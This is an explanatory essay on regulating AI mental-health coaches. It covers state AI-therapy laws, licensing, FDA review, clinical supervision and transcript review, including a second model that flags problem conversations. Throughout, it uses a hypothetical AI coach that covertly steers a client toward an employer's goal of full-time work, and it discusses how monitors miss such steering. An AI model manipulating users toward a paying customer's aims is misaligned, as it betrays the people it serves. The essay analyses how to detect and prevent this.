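### Brokamp's challenge to licensing itself

Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist, goes further than Chiles did by arguing that requiring a license to practice talk therapy violates her freedom of speech. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November 2026 that Brokamp moved her practice online during the pandemic and took clients in New York and Washington, D.C., under temporary rules. When those rules expired, both places told her to get a local license, and she sued both. She lost in New York but won in the federal district court in D.C., and the D.C. case is now before the appeals court.

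The Institute for Justice, the law firm representing her, thinks the same argument applies to every job that consists of talking or advising, including a lawyer's. That is a radical position, but *Chiles* has made it easier to defend. If therapy is speech, then a license to practice it is permission to speak, which governments normally can't require.

The cases differ because D.C. isn't trying to control what Brokamp tells her clients. Reason compares two older Supreme Court rulings. In 1972 the Court struck down a Chicago ban on picketing near schools because it made an exception for labor disputes, so its application depended on what the signs said. In 1989 the Court upheld a New York rule that made performers in Central Park use the city's sound equipment, whatever they were playing. A licensing law seems closer to the sound equipment rule. But D.C. has to look at the subject of a conversation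 to tell whether it is therapy, so Brokamp can argue that the law depends on content.

Language in *Chiles* helps both sides. The majority seemed to treat licensing laws as normal when it said that they have traditionally dealt with qualifications. But Brokamp can quote its remark that states only began licensing counselors in 1976. If she wins, laws that only restrict who may use a professional title would probably be safer than laws that restrict who may do the work, because a state can punish people for falsely claiming a license without deciding who may talk to whom.

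### What the state laws on AI therapy forbid

Several states have extended their licensing laws to AI since 2025, but published counts of these laws differ. *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, listed five states with therapy chatbot laws in April 2026: Idaho, Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee and Utah. In July, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) counted five new laws that year, plus the earlier ones in Illinois and Nevada. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

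Those seven laws differ in the same way as older licensing laws. Some reserve the work for licensed professionals, while others only restrict what a company may claim, so "ban" is the wrong word for at least two of them.

| State | Does the law forbid offering AI therapy to the public? | What else may a company not do? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Advertise such therapy |
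| Maine | Yes, unless a licensed professional provides it | Advertise such therapy |
| Rhode Island | Yes, unless a licensed, credentialed or certified person conducts it | Advertise such therapy |
| Vermont | Yes, unless a mental health professional provides it | Advertise such therapy |
| Nevada | Yes, if the system is specifically programmed for it | Claim that the system can provide professional care |
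| Colorado | No | Claim that the system provides psychotherapy or matches a licensed person's services |
| Tennessee | No | Claim that the system is, or can act as, a qualified professional |

Illinois has the broadest law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. It exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Taken literally, "improve" and "behavioral health" could cover a lot, including a human coach who helps people stop smoking.

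The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), in the version amended by the Senate, copies much of this but leaves out "improve", so only services to diagnose or treat count as therapy. This omission probably excludes most coaching from the law.

According to the law firm Orrick, Maine prohibits anyone from offering therapy through an internet-based AI system unless a licensed professional provides the service. As introduced, the Maine Legislature's bill, *LD 2082*, had a definition as broad as the one in Illinois, covering services to diagnose, treat "or improve" mental or behavioral health.

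The stated purpose of Vermont's act is to ensure that professionals deliver mental health services and that AI systems don't do so independently. But its list of professionals includes unlicensed psychotherapists and "any other professional who provides mental health services", so it mainly reserves the work for humans. The act also defines these services as ones provided through therapeutic communications "and therapeutic decisions", meaning final decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A company could argue that its chatbot falls outside this definition because it only talks and never makes such decisions.

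The Nevada Legislature wrote separate rules for claims and for programming. A provider may not suggest that its system is a therapist or can provide professional care. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a human did it. The programming rule covers a purpose-built therapy bot even if the company never calls it a therapist. It probably doesn't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which most people seeking this kind of help seem to use.

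Colorado came close to a law like the one in Illinois. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026), as introduced, would have made it unlawful to offer psychotherapy to the public unless a regulated professional provided it. The enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), omits that clause but limits how therapists use AI and bans misleading descriptions. The ban covers the chatbot's own messages as well as advertising, so a provider breaks the law if its chatbot tells a user that it is a licensed counselor. It also covers claims that a user's data is as confidential as it would be with a therapist. The final text does not stop a company from offering an AI therapy chatbot under an honest description, although Becker's Behavioral Health reported that the law prohibits such chatbots.

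Tennessee's SB 1580 prohibits developers and deployers from advertising or representing that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional (LexBlog, 2026). It took effect on July 1, 2026. Idaho has a similar rule. Nebraska does too, and it also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI (Hooper Lundy, *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*). Utah allows mental health chatbots that make certain disclosures.

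California nearly joined the states that restrict claims, but the governor vetoed its bill, SB 903. The bill would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy and added rules for AI in formal health care, according to an August article, *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026).

States also differ on what a licensed therapist may do with AI. In Illinois, she may use it for notes and billing but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients. Colorado permits such communication only if she takes part in real time. Rhode Island lets the AI talk to her clients when she isn't there, provided she has an established relationship with them and keeps reasonable oversight of how they use it. Rhode Island's approach is the most practical for support between sessions, but how well it works depends heavily on how much of the chat she reads.

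### Products labeled coaching or wellness

The Colorado General Assembly exempted tools for coaching, goal setting, journaling, mood monitoring and about a dozen other purposes from its rules, provided that the tools don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly state that they are no substitute for clinical care. The sleep client's program would qualify if it added that statement in one conspicuous line.

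In other states the outcome depends on definitions that no court seems to have tested yet. Bad sleep can be a symptom of depression, a disorder in its own right, or the result of a noisy street, so a coach that helps with it might "improve" behavioral health under Illinois law without "treating" anything under Rhode Island law. The self-help exceptions are also vague. They clearly cover a workbook, but it is less clear whether they cover a chatbot that remembers a user's divorce and asks about it the next week. Nevada's exception is narrower than it looks, because it protects advertisements and other statements about self-help products but doesn't expressly allow a provider to program one to act as a therapist.

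The insurer Travelers offers injured workers a chatbot that, according to the researchers who studied it, delivers cognitive behavioral therapy. A company that describes its product that way would have trouble also calling it a wellness tool. A company that describes the same product as "resilience coaching" could more easily do so, although users would get the same conversations.

This gives providers a reason to be less open about what their products do. It also doesn't address steering, because each law applies based on the kind of service the coach provides or what the company calls it, and none covers whose goals the coach is working toward. A provider could comply with all seven laws and still sell an employer a coach that nudges people back to full-time hours.

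### Whether these laws would survive a challenge

*Chiles* threatens some of these laws more than others. The rules on claims look the safest, because it is false to call a chatbot a licensed therapist, and states have always been able to punish fraud. States also have strong legal grounds for requiring sellers to disclose plain facts, such as that the user is talking to a machine.

Laws that reserve therapy for licensed professionals are more open to free-speech challenges. Illinois can't defend its act by calling therapy a service instead of speech, because the majority in *Chiles* held that a label doesn't settle the question. But the act doesn't favor any opinion, since it bans a chatbot that helps gay teenagers accept themselves as well as one that tries to change their orientation. It therefore resembles the neutral laws that Kagan wanted to leave for another case, and the D.C. law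 that Brokamp is challenging. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, the bans on AI therapy rely largely on the states' power to license mental health professionals. If Brokamp wins on appeal, providers of AI therapy will have a much better argument against the bans.

It also isn't clear whose speech a chatbot's output is. It could be the provider's or nobody's, and a user might claim a right to receive it in either case. A state could argue that if there is no speaker, restricting the output doesn't limit anyone's freedom of speech. The provider can reply that it chose the instructions and trained the model to follow them, though this would somewhat weaken any claim that it isn't responsible for the advice.

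### Medical-device review

Medical-device review at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the other existing way for a government to check an AI coach before people use it. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The maker then normally has to show the agency that the product is reasonably safe and effective for that use. Federal law does not count software as a device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, so a company can often avoid review by wording its claims carefully.

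The FDA has authorized a few apps for mental disorders. For example, in 2024 it cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for adults with depression who already take medication. Rejoyn leads patients through fixed exercises and lessons. Chatbots that generate their answers as they go are harder to review. The FDA had not authorized any for mental health when one of its advisory committees met to discuss them in November 2025.

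Some state legislatures have made exceptions for AI tools that federal agencies have cleared or authorized. The Rhode Island General Assembly exempted any AI tool that the FDA has cleared. Vermont lets professionals use FDA-authorized products with clients if they prescribe or recommend the products and review the services. According to Orrick, Maine makes exceptions for approved research and for AI-based treatment authorized by the US Department of Health and Human Services or the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency.

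The Colorado General Assembly exempted FDA-authorized behavioral health products only if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, although treating a disorder is usually the reason for seeking authorization. The exemption also covers products that the FDA could regulate but has chosen not to, and it may mainly help those.

Device review checks quality better than a human license in one respect, because the FDA looks at evidence about patients' results and a licensing board doesn't. But device review might not reveal steering. If the sleep client's coach were reviewed as a treatment for insomnia, the trial would measure how well people slept, and the coach would pass if they slept better. The trial wouldn't show whether they also went back to full-time work unless somebody thought to measure it.

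### A license for a model

Very few lawmakers have proposed giving a license to an AI system. The laws that MultiState calls "AI professional licensing laws" protect licenses that humans hold. The closest proposal in Congress is the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a House bill that would let an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs, if the state allows it and the FDA has authorized the system for that purpose. The bill has not become law, and it does not cover counseling. A state could still create a license for AI coaches with the same parts as a counselor's license, but it would need to change each part.

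An examination would be the easiest part of licensure to copy, but also the easiest to get wrong. An examiner would learn little about a model from written questions, since a model can state a rule correctly and still break it under pressure. In the Chinese benchmark, many breaches came only after the first reply. A useful examination would consist of many long conversations with simulated clients. The questions would have to stay secret, because providers would otherwise train their models on them, and a model can memorize far more test material than a human candidate can.

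The bigger difficulty is that an AI coach can change overnight, while a counselor changes little in the month after passing a licensing exam. The provider can replace the coach's model or just rewrite its instructions, which may change the coach's behavior just as much. If the license covers the company, it provides little information about the product clients use. If it covers one exact version, the provider needs a new license every few weeks and may delay a safety fix to avoid the paperwork.

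FDA guidance completed in December 2024 lets the maker of an AI device submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. The maker may then make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan may need a new review. A licensing board could take the same approach to AI coaches. It might let a provider correct hotline numbers or reduce errors if the updated coach passes a fixed set of tests, but require a new examination if the provider changes the underlying model or the coach's goal.

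To guard against steering, the board would have to treat the instructions as part of the licensed product, including any that a provider adds for a particular employer or insurer. Otherwise a provider could get its license with the version that private customers use and then sell a different one to the sleep client's employer. The board would only need to compare the goal in the instructions with the goal the client was told about, not judge whether full-time work is good for people. This would also avoid the kind of viewpoint rule that brought down Colorado's law.

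A license also sets a scope of practice, meaning the tasks it permits. A counselor who is not licensed to diagnose knows not to do so. A general chatbot has no such limits by default, and users will ask it about their marriage, their medication and their tax return. The provider would have to build limits in, and the board would have to check that they still hold after an hour of conversation.

A licensing board's power over counselors comes from the threat of revoking their licenses. A counselor who loses her license may leave a few dozen clients without help, but revoking a popular AI coach's license could cut off a million people at once, some of them in crisis. A board might hesitate to do that, so it would need milder options, such as making the provider return to an earlier version or stop taking new users. The threat also works only where unlicensed AI coaching is illegal. In a state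 that restricts only how providers describe their services, a company that lost its license could remove the word "therapy" from its website and keep operating.

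## Clinical supervision

Clinical supervision is the regular review of a counselor's cases by a more senior clinician, done while the counseling is still going on and can be changed. A supervisor is more likely to learn what happens in a counselor's sessions than a licensing board, which seldom finds out unless a client complains.

Alfonsson, Spännargård and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patients in cognitive-behavioral therapy*, define clinical supervision as training tailored to one therapist and to patients the therapist is currently treating, so a workshop on therapy skills doesn't count. They also note that many countries don't require supervisors to have special training.

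### What happens in a supervision session

A counselor in training usually meets her supervisor once a week for about an hour. She picks a client or two, describes the latest sessions, and explains where she got stuck. The supervisor asks questions, suggests what to try next, and sometimes plays the client so the counselor can practice a difficult conversation.

How much a supervisor learns about a session depends on what the counselor brings to supervision. A counselor who relies on memory or notes reports only the moments she noticed and chose to mention. A recording also contains the remarks she ignored. In live supervision, the supervisor watches the session as it happens. In one version, called bug-in-the-eye, the supervisor types advice onto a screen that only the counselor can see.

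These differences would have mattered a lot for the sleep client. A counselor reporting from memory would probably have mentioned that the client missed her old team and forgotten that a free afternoon had done her good. A supervisor watching live could have typed "ask about the afternoon" to the counselor.

Besides advising a trainee, a supervisor can order a different treatment plan, sit in on a session, or move the client to another counselor. She can also give the trainee a bad evaluation or refuse to sign off on the supervised hours that a license requires. She also shares responsibility for clients she may never have met, and a court may hold her or the clinic liable for the trainee's mistakes.

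Licensed clinicians mostly rely on consultation, in which a colleague gives an opinion on a hard case. In most US states this is optional. The clinician decides which cases to bring, can ignore the advice, and remains responsible for the client. An American counselor who has been licensed for ten years and works for an employer's coaching program may have no supervisor. Britain's main counseling association, however, expects its members to have supervision for as long as they practice.

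### How often supervisors look at the actual work

The most detailed evidence comes from public mental health clinics in Washington State. Dorsey, Kerns and colleagues (2018), in *Objective coding of content and techniques in workplace-based supervision of an EBT*, scored recordings of 438 supervision sessions between 28 supervisors and 70 clinicians using a therapy for traumatized children. The average session lasted 26 minutes and covered about two cases, at 12.4 minutes per case.

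| What the supervisor did | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Listened supportively | 99% |
| Gathered information | 97% |
| Made clinical suggestions | 86% |
| Checked whether the clinician was following the method | 64% |
| Had the clinician rehearse a skill | 16% |
| Looked at actual practice, such as a recording | 5% |

The 5% is a high estimate because it includes sessions in which the supervisor looked at something the child had written. The supervisors had volunteered and knew that researchers would listen, so supervision elsewhere is unlikely to be more thorough. Two earlier self-report surveys put the use of recordings at 13% and nearly 20%.

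Psychotherapy trainees in Germany need supervision for at least every fourth therapy session they conduct. *Topics and techniques in clinical supervision in psychotherapy training* (Weck, Kaufmann and Witthöft, 2017) reports a survey of 791 of these trainees, 46% of whom said that their supervisors never used recordings. Ethical issues were among the three least common topics in supervision, averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (often).

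The goals of therapy averaged above 3, which is more encouraging, because a supervisor who regularly asks about goals has a fair chance of catching a counselor who openly pursues her own. But the supervisor relies on the counselor's answer. If she says the client would like to go back to work, a supervisor without a recording can't tell whose idea that was.

Supervisors describe their own practice more favorably than trainees do. In a survey of Australian supervisors that Weck and colleagues cite, 29% said they never reviewed recordings. In a survey of British supervisors, 99% said they used recordings at least sometimes, but about half of British therapists in an older survey said their supervision never involved recordings. The British supervisors held senior training roles, so they may have been more diligent than most.

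Recordings take time to review, and many counselors dread being heard. *Improving the quality of counseling and clinical supervision in opioid treatment programs* describes a test of supervision software in which 11 counselors could record their sessions. Over nine months they recorded 426 of roughly 7,920 sessions, with individual counselors recording between 0 and 125. Patients had to consent, which explains some of the missing recordings. But when counselors can choose what to record, a supervisor may hear mainly the sessions that went well.

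American doctoral programs in psychology have a firmer rule. According to George Mason University's *APA Observation Standards*, every evaluation of a student's clinical placement must be based partly on direct observation, either live or electronic. The rule ensures that someone sees the student at work, though possibly only once or twice.

### Whether supervision helps

*The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) covers 32 studies with 1,614 supervised therapists and 2,282 patients. Thirteen of the studies were similar enough to pool.

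The pooled results are Hedges' *g* values, which express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average. To calculate *g*, one subtracts the comparison group's average from the supervised group's average, divides by the standard deviation, and multiplies by 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the number of people in both groups. The last step corrects for the fact that small studies tend to exaggerate differences. If scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.24 means that the supervised therapists' patients ended up 2.4 points less depressed on average.

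| Outcome | All comparisons | Against no supervision | Against another kind of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' symptoms (negative is better) | −0.24 (−0.48 to 0.00) | −0.28 | −0.11 |
| Therapists' competence | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.95 (0.14 to 1.76) | 0.12 (−0.54 to 0.78) |
| Relationship between therapist and patient | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 1.12 (0.21 to 2.03) | 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) |

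The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which roughly show how large or small the true effect could be, given the data. Supervision could improve patients' symptoms by about half a standard deviation, not at all, or by some amount in between. Neither of the two separate figures for symptoms was statistically significant.

The results for therapists look better. A *g* of 0.95 would put the average supervised therapist ahead of about 83% of unsupervised ones in competence, but that estimate comes from only three comparisons. The kind of supervision seems to matter much less than whether therapists get any. Most trials that compared two kinds varied the technology, such as live versus recorded video, so they couldn't show much about what supervisors should discuss.

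Supervision had mixed effects on adherence, meaning how closely therapists follow the method they are supposed to use. Two controlled trials found no significant difference between kinds of supervision. A third found better adherence with live supervision than with none, and studies without a control group mostly reported improvement.

Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of all three pooled results as very low. Only three of the 16 randomized trials had a low risk of bias, and all 16 of the other studies had a serious or critical risk. Supervision probably makes therapists more skilled and improves their relationships with patients, since both effects were large compared with no supervision. It is still unclear whether supervision relieves patients' symptoms, even though many countries require it.

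### What the trials leave out

Schreyer and colleagues did not analyze any outcomes about imposed goals or how directive the therapists were. The closest outcome is in one of the trials they included. Smith, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Training Substance Abuse Clinicians in Motivational Interviewing Using Live Supervision Via Teleconferencing*, sent 97 drug treatment counselors to a two-day workshop. A third then had five weekly sessions of live supervision while they practiced on actors, a third had supervision based on recordings, and the rest had only the workshop.

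The researchers later rated the counselors' sessions with real clients. Compared with the workshop alone, live supervision improved empathy and reduced behavior that conflicts with motivational interviewing, such as confronting clients or giving advice without permission. This is decent evidence that supervision can soften a counselor's manner, but it doesn't show whether supervision affects a counselor's aims, because everyone in a drug program presumably agrees on how the client should change.

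Making a coach more skilled could even make its hidden steering more effective. The sleep client liked and trusted her coach. A supervisor who taught the coach to listen more warmly would have raised its scores for competence and for the relationship, and the client would have returned to full-time hours sooner.

Nobody knows whether supervision limits how much counselors steer their clients. It plausibly does when the supervisor listens to recordings and knows what the client originally asked for. Researchers could test this fairly easily by writing down each client's goals at the first session, assigning counselors at random to supervision with or without recordings, and having judges who don't know the assignment record which of the client's remarks the counselor followed up.

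### What counselors keep from their supervisors

Trainees have good reasons to hide their mistakes, because the person who helps them also grades them. In a 1996 study by Nicholas Ladany and colleagues, 97.2% of trainee therapists had withheld something from their supervisors, with an average of about eight things over 15 sessions. *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* (Apostol, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 44% had concealed clinical mistakes, such as an incomplete risk assessment. In another 1996 study, cited in the Psychotherapy Bulletin, 47% admitted that they fairly often told their supervisors what the supervisors wanted to hear.

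Later surveys found similar results. Apostol and colleagues cite one in which 84.3% of trainees had withheld something in their most recent session alone. When Cook, Welfare and Romero asked 110 counselors in training to describe something *significant* they had kept from their current supervisor, 60% gave an example.

Of those examples of what trainees withheld from their supervisors, 27% were bad feelings about the supervisor, 24% were observations about clients, and 23% were clinical mistakes. Trainees most often kept quiet because they wanted to look good. They also did so because they thought the matter unimportant, which is more worrying for steering, since a counselor who doesn't realize she is nudging a client won't tell her supervisor about it.

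Supervision can also be inadequate or harmful. *Inadequate and Harmful Clinical Supervision* (Ellis et al., 2014) set out ten criteria for minimally adequate supervision and reported a survey of 363 supervisees. It classified 93.0% as currently receiving inadequate supervision and 35.3% as receiving harmful supervision. Cook and Ellis later surveyed 310 people working toward a license in 16 US jurisdictions and found rates of 77.7% for inadequate supervision and 30% for harmful supervision, or 62.3% on a broader definition of harm.

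The finding that 93% of supervision is inadequate may reflect a strict standard. The figures for harm are harder to attribute to strictness, since the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy includes threats and sexual overtures among its examples. Those figures measure harm to supervisees and don't show how many clients were harmed. Cook and Ellis also found that supervisees often didn't recognize bad supervision. Supervisees who had a written contract with their supervisor were less likely to have inadequate supervision.

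A supervisor usually works for the same organization as the counselor, as all the supervisors in the Washington clinics did. If the sleep client's employer ran its own counseling service, it would also pay the supervisor, who might hear a recording, recognize exactly what the counselor was doing, and praise the counselor for it.

### Staff who read an AI coach's conversations

The provider of an AI coach can keep every word of every conversation, a far more complete record than any human service has. A supervisor can therefore review what was said instead of relying, as in counseling, on an account from memory that may be flattering. The record should also include the provider's instructions to the coach, because an employer's aim is much easier to find there than in a friendly question about an employee's old team.

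In Michael Heinz and colleagues' 2025 trial of Therabot, the Dartmouth chatbot, staff read the chatbot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it gave medical advice. The 106 people in the treatment group used it for about six hours each, so staff intervened about once every 23 hours of conversation. A research team can manage that rate, but a service with a million ten-minute conversations a day would need about 7,000 interventions daily to match it.

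Reading coaching conversations after they happen works better for gradual problems than for emergencies. A day's delay hardly matters when an AI coach takes two months to change someone's mind, but it could be fatal for a suicidal user.

Clinicians could instead approve each message before the coach sends it. This could stop dangerous advice from reaching anyone, and it resembles live supervision, except that the supervisor has a veto. But users would have to wait for every reply, even at night, and reviewers who approve hundreds of sensible messages in a row tend to stop reading closely. Approval would also do little to prevent steering. No single question to the sleep client was objectionable, so a reviewer would have approved them all.

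Supervisors of human helpers usually review only a sample of sessions. *A Supervision Framework for Task-Shared Mental Health Workers* describes a program in which the supervisor listens to a random 10% or so of recordings, plus any that the worker asks for help with. In the chronic pain trial described in *Comparing the clinical and cost-effectiveness of remote (telehealth and online) cognitive behavioral therapy-based treatments*, reviewers check a random 5% of each health coach's sessions for six months after the coach becomes proficient. From one year after training, they check only one session every six months. If a session falls short, they review more until the coach meets the standard again.

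### How many reviewers a million conversations need

A large provider could plausibly handle a million conversations a day, since 10% of US adults told Pew they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a conversation and write down a judgment, and can do this for six hours a day. The total hours of review needed each day are the number of conversations, times the share that reviewers read, times ten, divided by 60.

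| Share read | Conversations read per day | Reviewer hours per day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 166,667 | 27,778 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 16,667 | 2,778 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 8,333 | 1,389 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,667 | 278 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 167 | 28 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17 | 3 |

Reading everything would take more than four times as many clinicians as Talkspace has. Approving messages in advance would take at least that many, because reviewers would have to be on duty whenever users are awake. At $50 an hour, reading a 1% sample would cost about $30 million a year, which only a large company could afford.

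Reviewers can find common faults quickly even if they read only 0.1% of conversations. If one conversation in a thousand contains a certain mistake, reviewers who read 1,000 conversations a day have a 63% chance of seeing it on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. Every user talks to the same software, so one fix corrects the mistake for everybody, whereas a human supervisor has to correct each counselor separately.

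The same sample would almost certainly miss the sleep client. If 200 of her employer's staff talk to the coach each day, reviewers would read one of those conversations every five days. A larger sample doesn't solve this either. If she talks to the coach twice a week for eight weeks and reviewers read a random 1% of conversations, the chance that they read at least two of her 16 is about 1%. Two conversations are hardly enough to show which of her remarks the coach repeatedly fails to follow up on.

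Reviewers would do better to sample clients than conversations, and to draw some from every version of the coach that the provider sells. For a provider with 500 employers as customers, reviewers could pick 20 clients from each employer every quarter and read all of their conversations. At 16 conversations per client, this would take about 26,700 hours a quarter, or around 50 reviewers working each day. That is a fraction of the staff needed for a 1% random sample, and reviewers would read each client's whole history alongside the employer's instructions.

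### A second model as supervisor

A provider could also have another AI model read every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to people. *First, Do No Harm* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a purpose-built supervisor, models trained to review novice counselors. They find the sentence that breaks an ethical principle, label the type of mistake, and explain why it could hurt the client.

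In one of their examples, a counselor tells a client from a family-centered culture, "You need to put yourself first." In the Brown University study, peer counselors saw a chatbot do nearly the same thing. So an AI supervisor can at least look for cases where a coach imposes values on a client.

Real sessions aren't labeled for ethical mistakes, so Xu and colleagues had a model play a novice who kept making one kind of mistake. They combined 15 kinds of mistake, plus good practice, with 106 client cases to produce 9,915 examples. In the last stage of training, they encouraged the supervisor model to write explanations that teach by basing part of its reward on whether a weaker model got better at spotting the mistake after reading them.

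The best version chose the right category 95% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-4o and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4 without the special training. Finding the exact sentences was harder. The model that did best at this caught about 91% of the bad sentences, but roughly a third of those it flagged were fine.

These scores come from simulated conversations in which the counselor was instructed to make mistakes, and a real coach's steering would be harder to spot. The evidence from people is limited. Six students felt more confident after reading the supervisor's feedback, but there was no comparison group, and greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean better counseling.

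False alarms are a bigger problem at scale than in a test. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains serious steering, and the second model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 900 real cases and nearly 50,000 harmless ones. Checking them all would take about as many people as checking a 5% random sample. But the random sample would contain only about 50 real cases, so the second model would still be well worth having.

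A supervisor model could also share the coach's blind spots, especially if the same company trained both. A model biased toward full-time work will not flag a coach that keeps asking about the team. The provider can reduce this risk by using a supervisor model from another company and asking it a narrower question than whether the session was ethical. For example, the provider could show it the goals the client stated in the first week and ask which of the coach's questions were unrelated to them.

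### Who reads the transcripts

In the Therabot trial, members of the team testing the product read the conversations and could correct it. Commercial providers could have their own staff do the same. Those staff would probably handle suicidal users and bad medical advice well, because the provider also wants to prevent harm in those cases. They would be poor at challenging an aim that a customer has paid for, since that customer partly funds their salaries.

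The reviewers who check for steering therefore need a different employer, perhaps a university clinic or an auditing firm that the provider pays but can't dismiss over a bad report. They also need some of a supervisor's powers over a trainee. They should be able to suspend an employer's version of the coach, have its instructions rewritten, and make the provider tell the affected clients. If they can only make recommendations, the provider can ignore them, just as a counselor can ignore a colleague's advice in a consultation.

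Outside review reduces clients' privacy. A provider can remove names before outsiders read anything, but a full history of someone's marriage, job and bad nights may still identify her. Some clients will say less if they know a stranger might read what they say. The provider should ask for consent before including anyone in the sample, as the opioid clinics did before recording, and the employer should never see who agreed.

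## Fidelity coding of recorded sessions

Fidelity coding means scoring a recorded session against a manual to see whether the counselor delivered the method as intended. The coder is usually a stranger who hears the session itself, so the counselor can't leave out the awkward parts as she can when describing it to a supervisor. The scores also let a clinic compare two counselors or check whether one has improved. One of the best-developed manuals is for motivational interviewing, which is much the same technique the sleep client's coach used.

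### Motivational interviewing

The psychologist William Miller first described motivational interviewing (MI) in 1983, after working with problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. It builds on the observation that most people have mixed feelings about a habit. A drinker may know that he is wrecking his marriage and still look forward to the bar all day. If a counselor argues for stopping, he will probably defend his drinking. In MI, she asks what worries him about his drinking, restates his answer a little more clearly, and asks him to say more, so that he himself makes the case for stopping.

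Motivational interviewing (MI) counselors call anything a client says in favor of changing "change talk", and anything in favor of staying the same "sustain talk". They try to get more change talk and less sustain talk, and they acknowledge that this is steering. Steering is easy to defend when a client has come to a clinic about his drinking.

### How a coder scores a session

The usual manual for MI is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) sets out the current version. The coder listens to a random 20-minute segment of a session. When the developers tried longer segments, coders had trouble concentrating and forming an overall impression.

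Before starting, the coder must be told the change goal, which is the behavior the session is meant to alter, and write it on the form. The goal must be something the client does, such as drinking less. "Becoming a better person" won't work, because coders can't agree on which remarks support it.

The coder then gives four global scores from 1 to 5. She starts each at 3 and moves up or down.

| Global score | What earns a 1 | What earns a 5 |
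|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | Paying no attention to the client's reasons for changing | Consistently drawing those reasons out and building on them |
| Softening sustain talk | Repeatedly exploring reasons not to change | Consistently moving the conversation away from those reasons |
| Partnership | Acting as the expert, prescribing goals or forcing an agenda | Sharing power, so that the client's ideas shape the session |
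| Empathy | Giving little or no attention to the client's point of view | Grasping what the client means but hasn't yet said |

She also counts particular behaviors. She splits the counselor's speech into utterances, each a complete thought, and gives each utterance at most one code. There are ten codes: giving information, persuading, persuading with permission, asking a question, simple reflection, complex reflection, affirming, seeking collaboration, emphasizing autonomy, and confronting. Greetings, small talk, and murmurs such as "okay" get no code.

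A reflection is a statement that restates something the client has just said. It is simple if it adds little and complex if it adds meaning or emphasis. Persuading is an open attempt to change the client's mind, or advice that doesn't acknowledge her freedom to ignore it. Even "I would recommend that you always wear a bike helmet" counts as persuading. The same advice counts as persuading with permission if the client asked for it, or if the counselor asks first or makes clear that the choice is the client's. Confronting covers arguing, shaming, warning and moralizing.

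When a coder can't decide whether a counselor's statement is persuading or giving information, she must code it as giving information. This protects counselors from unfair marks, but mild persuasion can then be coded as neutral information.

The summary scores come from simple formulas:

- Technical score = (cultivating change talk + softening sustain talk) / 2
- Relational score = (partnership + empathy) / 2
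- Percentage of complex reflections = complex reflections / all reflections × 100
- Reflection-to-question ratio = all reflections / questions
- MI-adherent total = seeking collaboration + affirming + emphasizing autonomy
- MI-nonadherent total = persuading + confronting

Persuading with permission counts toward neither total. Moyers and colleagues suggest two levels of competence.

| Measure | Fair | Good |
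|---|---|---|
| Technical score | 3 | 4 |
| Relational score | 3.5 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections per question | 1 | 2 |

These thresholds are based on expert opinion. Moyers and colleagues set none for the adherent and nonadherent totals because they had no data to support them.

### The sleep client's session, scored twice

Suppose a coder receives 20 minutes of audio from the fifth week of the sleep client's coaching. Better sleep is a result and not a behavior, so the form gives the change goal as "keep a regular sleep schedule". The coach spends about five minutes on sleep and the rest on whatever else the client brings up, which is mostly work. A few of the coach's remarks would earn these codes:

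| Coach's remark | Code |
|---|---|
| "You miss being part of something." | Complex reflection |
| "What would a full paycheck change for you?" | Question |
| "You enjoy a free afternoon, and you miss the team." | Complex reflection |
| "It's up to you, but I think getting up at seven every day would help." | Emphasizing autonomy; persuading with permission |

Over the whole segment, the coder counts 10 questions, 8 simple reflections and 12 complex ones. Complex reflections make up 12 of the 20 reflections, or 60%, and the reflection-to-question ratio is 20 / 10, or 2. She also counts two affirmations, two instances of seeking collaboration and one statement emphasizing autonomy, for an adherent total of 5. She counts no persuading without permission and no confronting, so the nonadherent total is 0.

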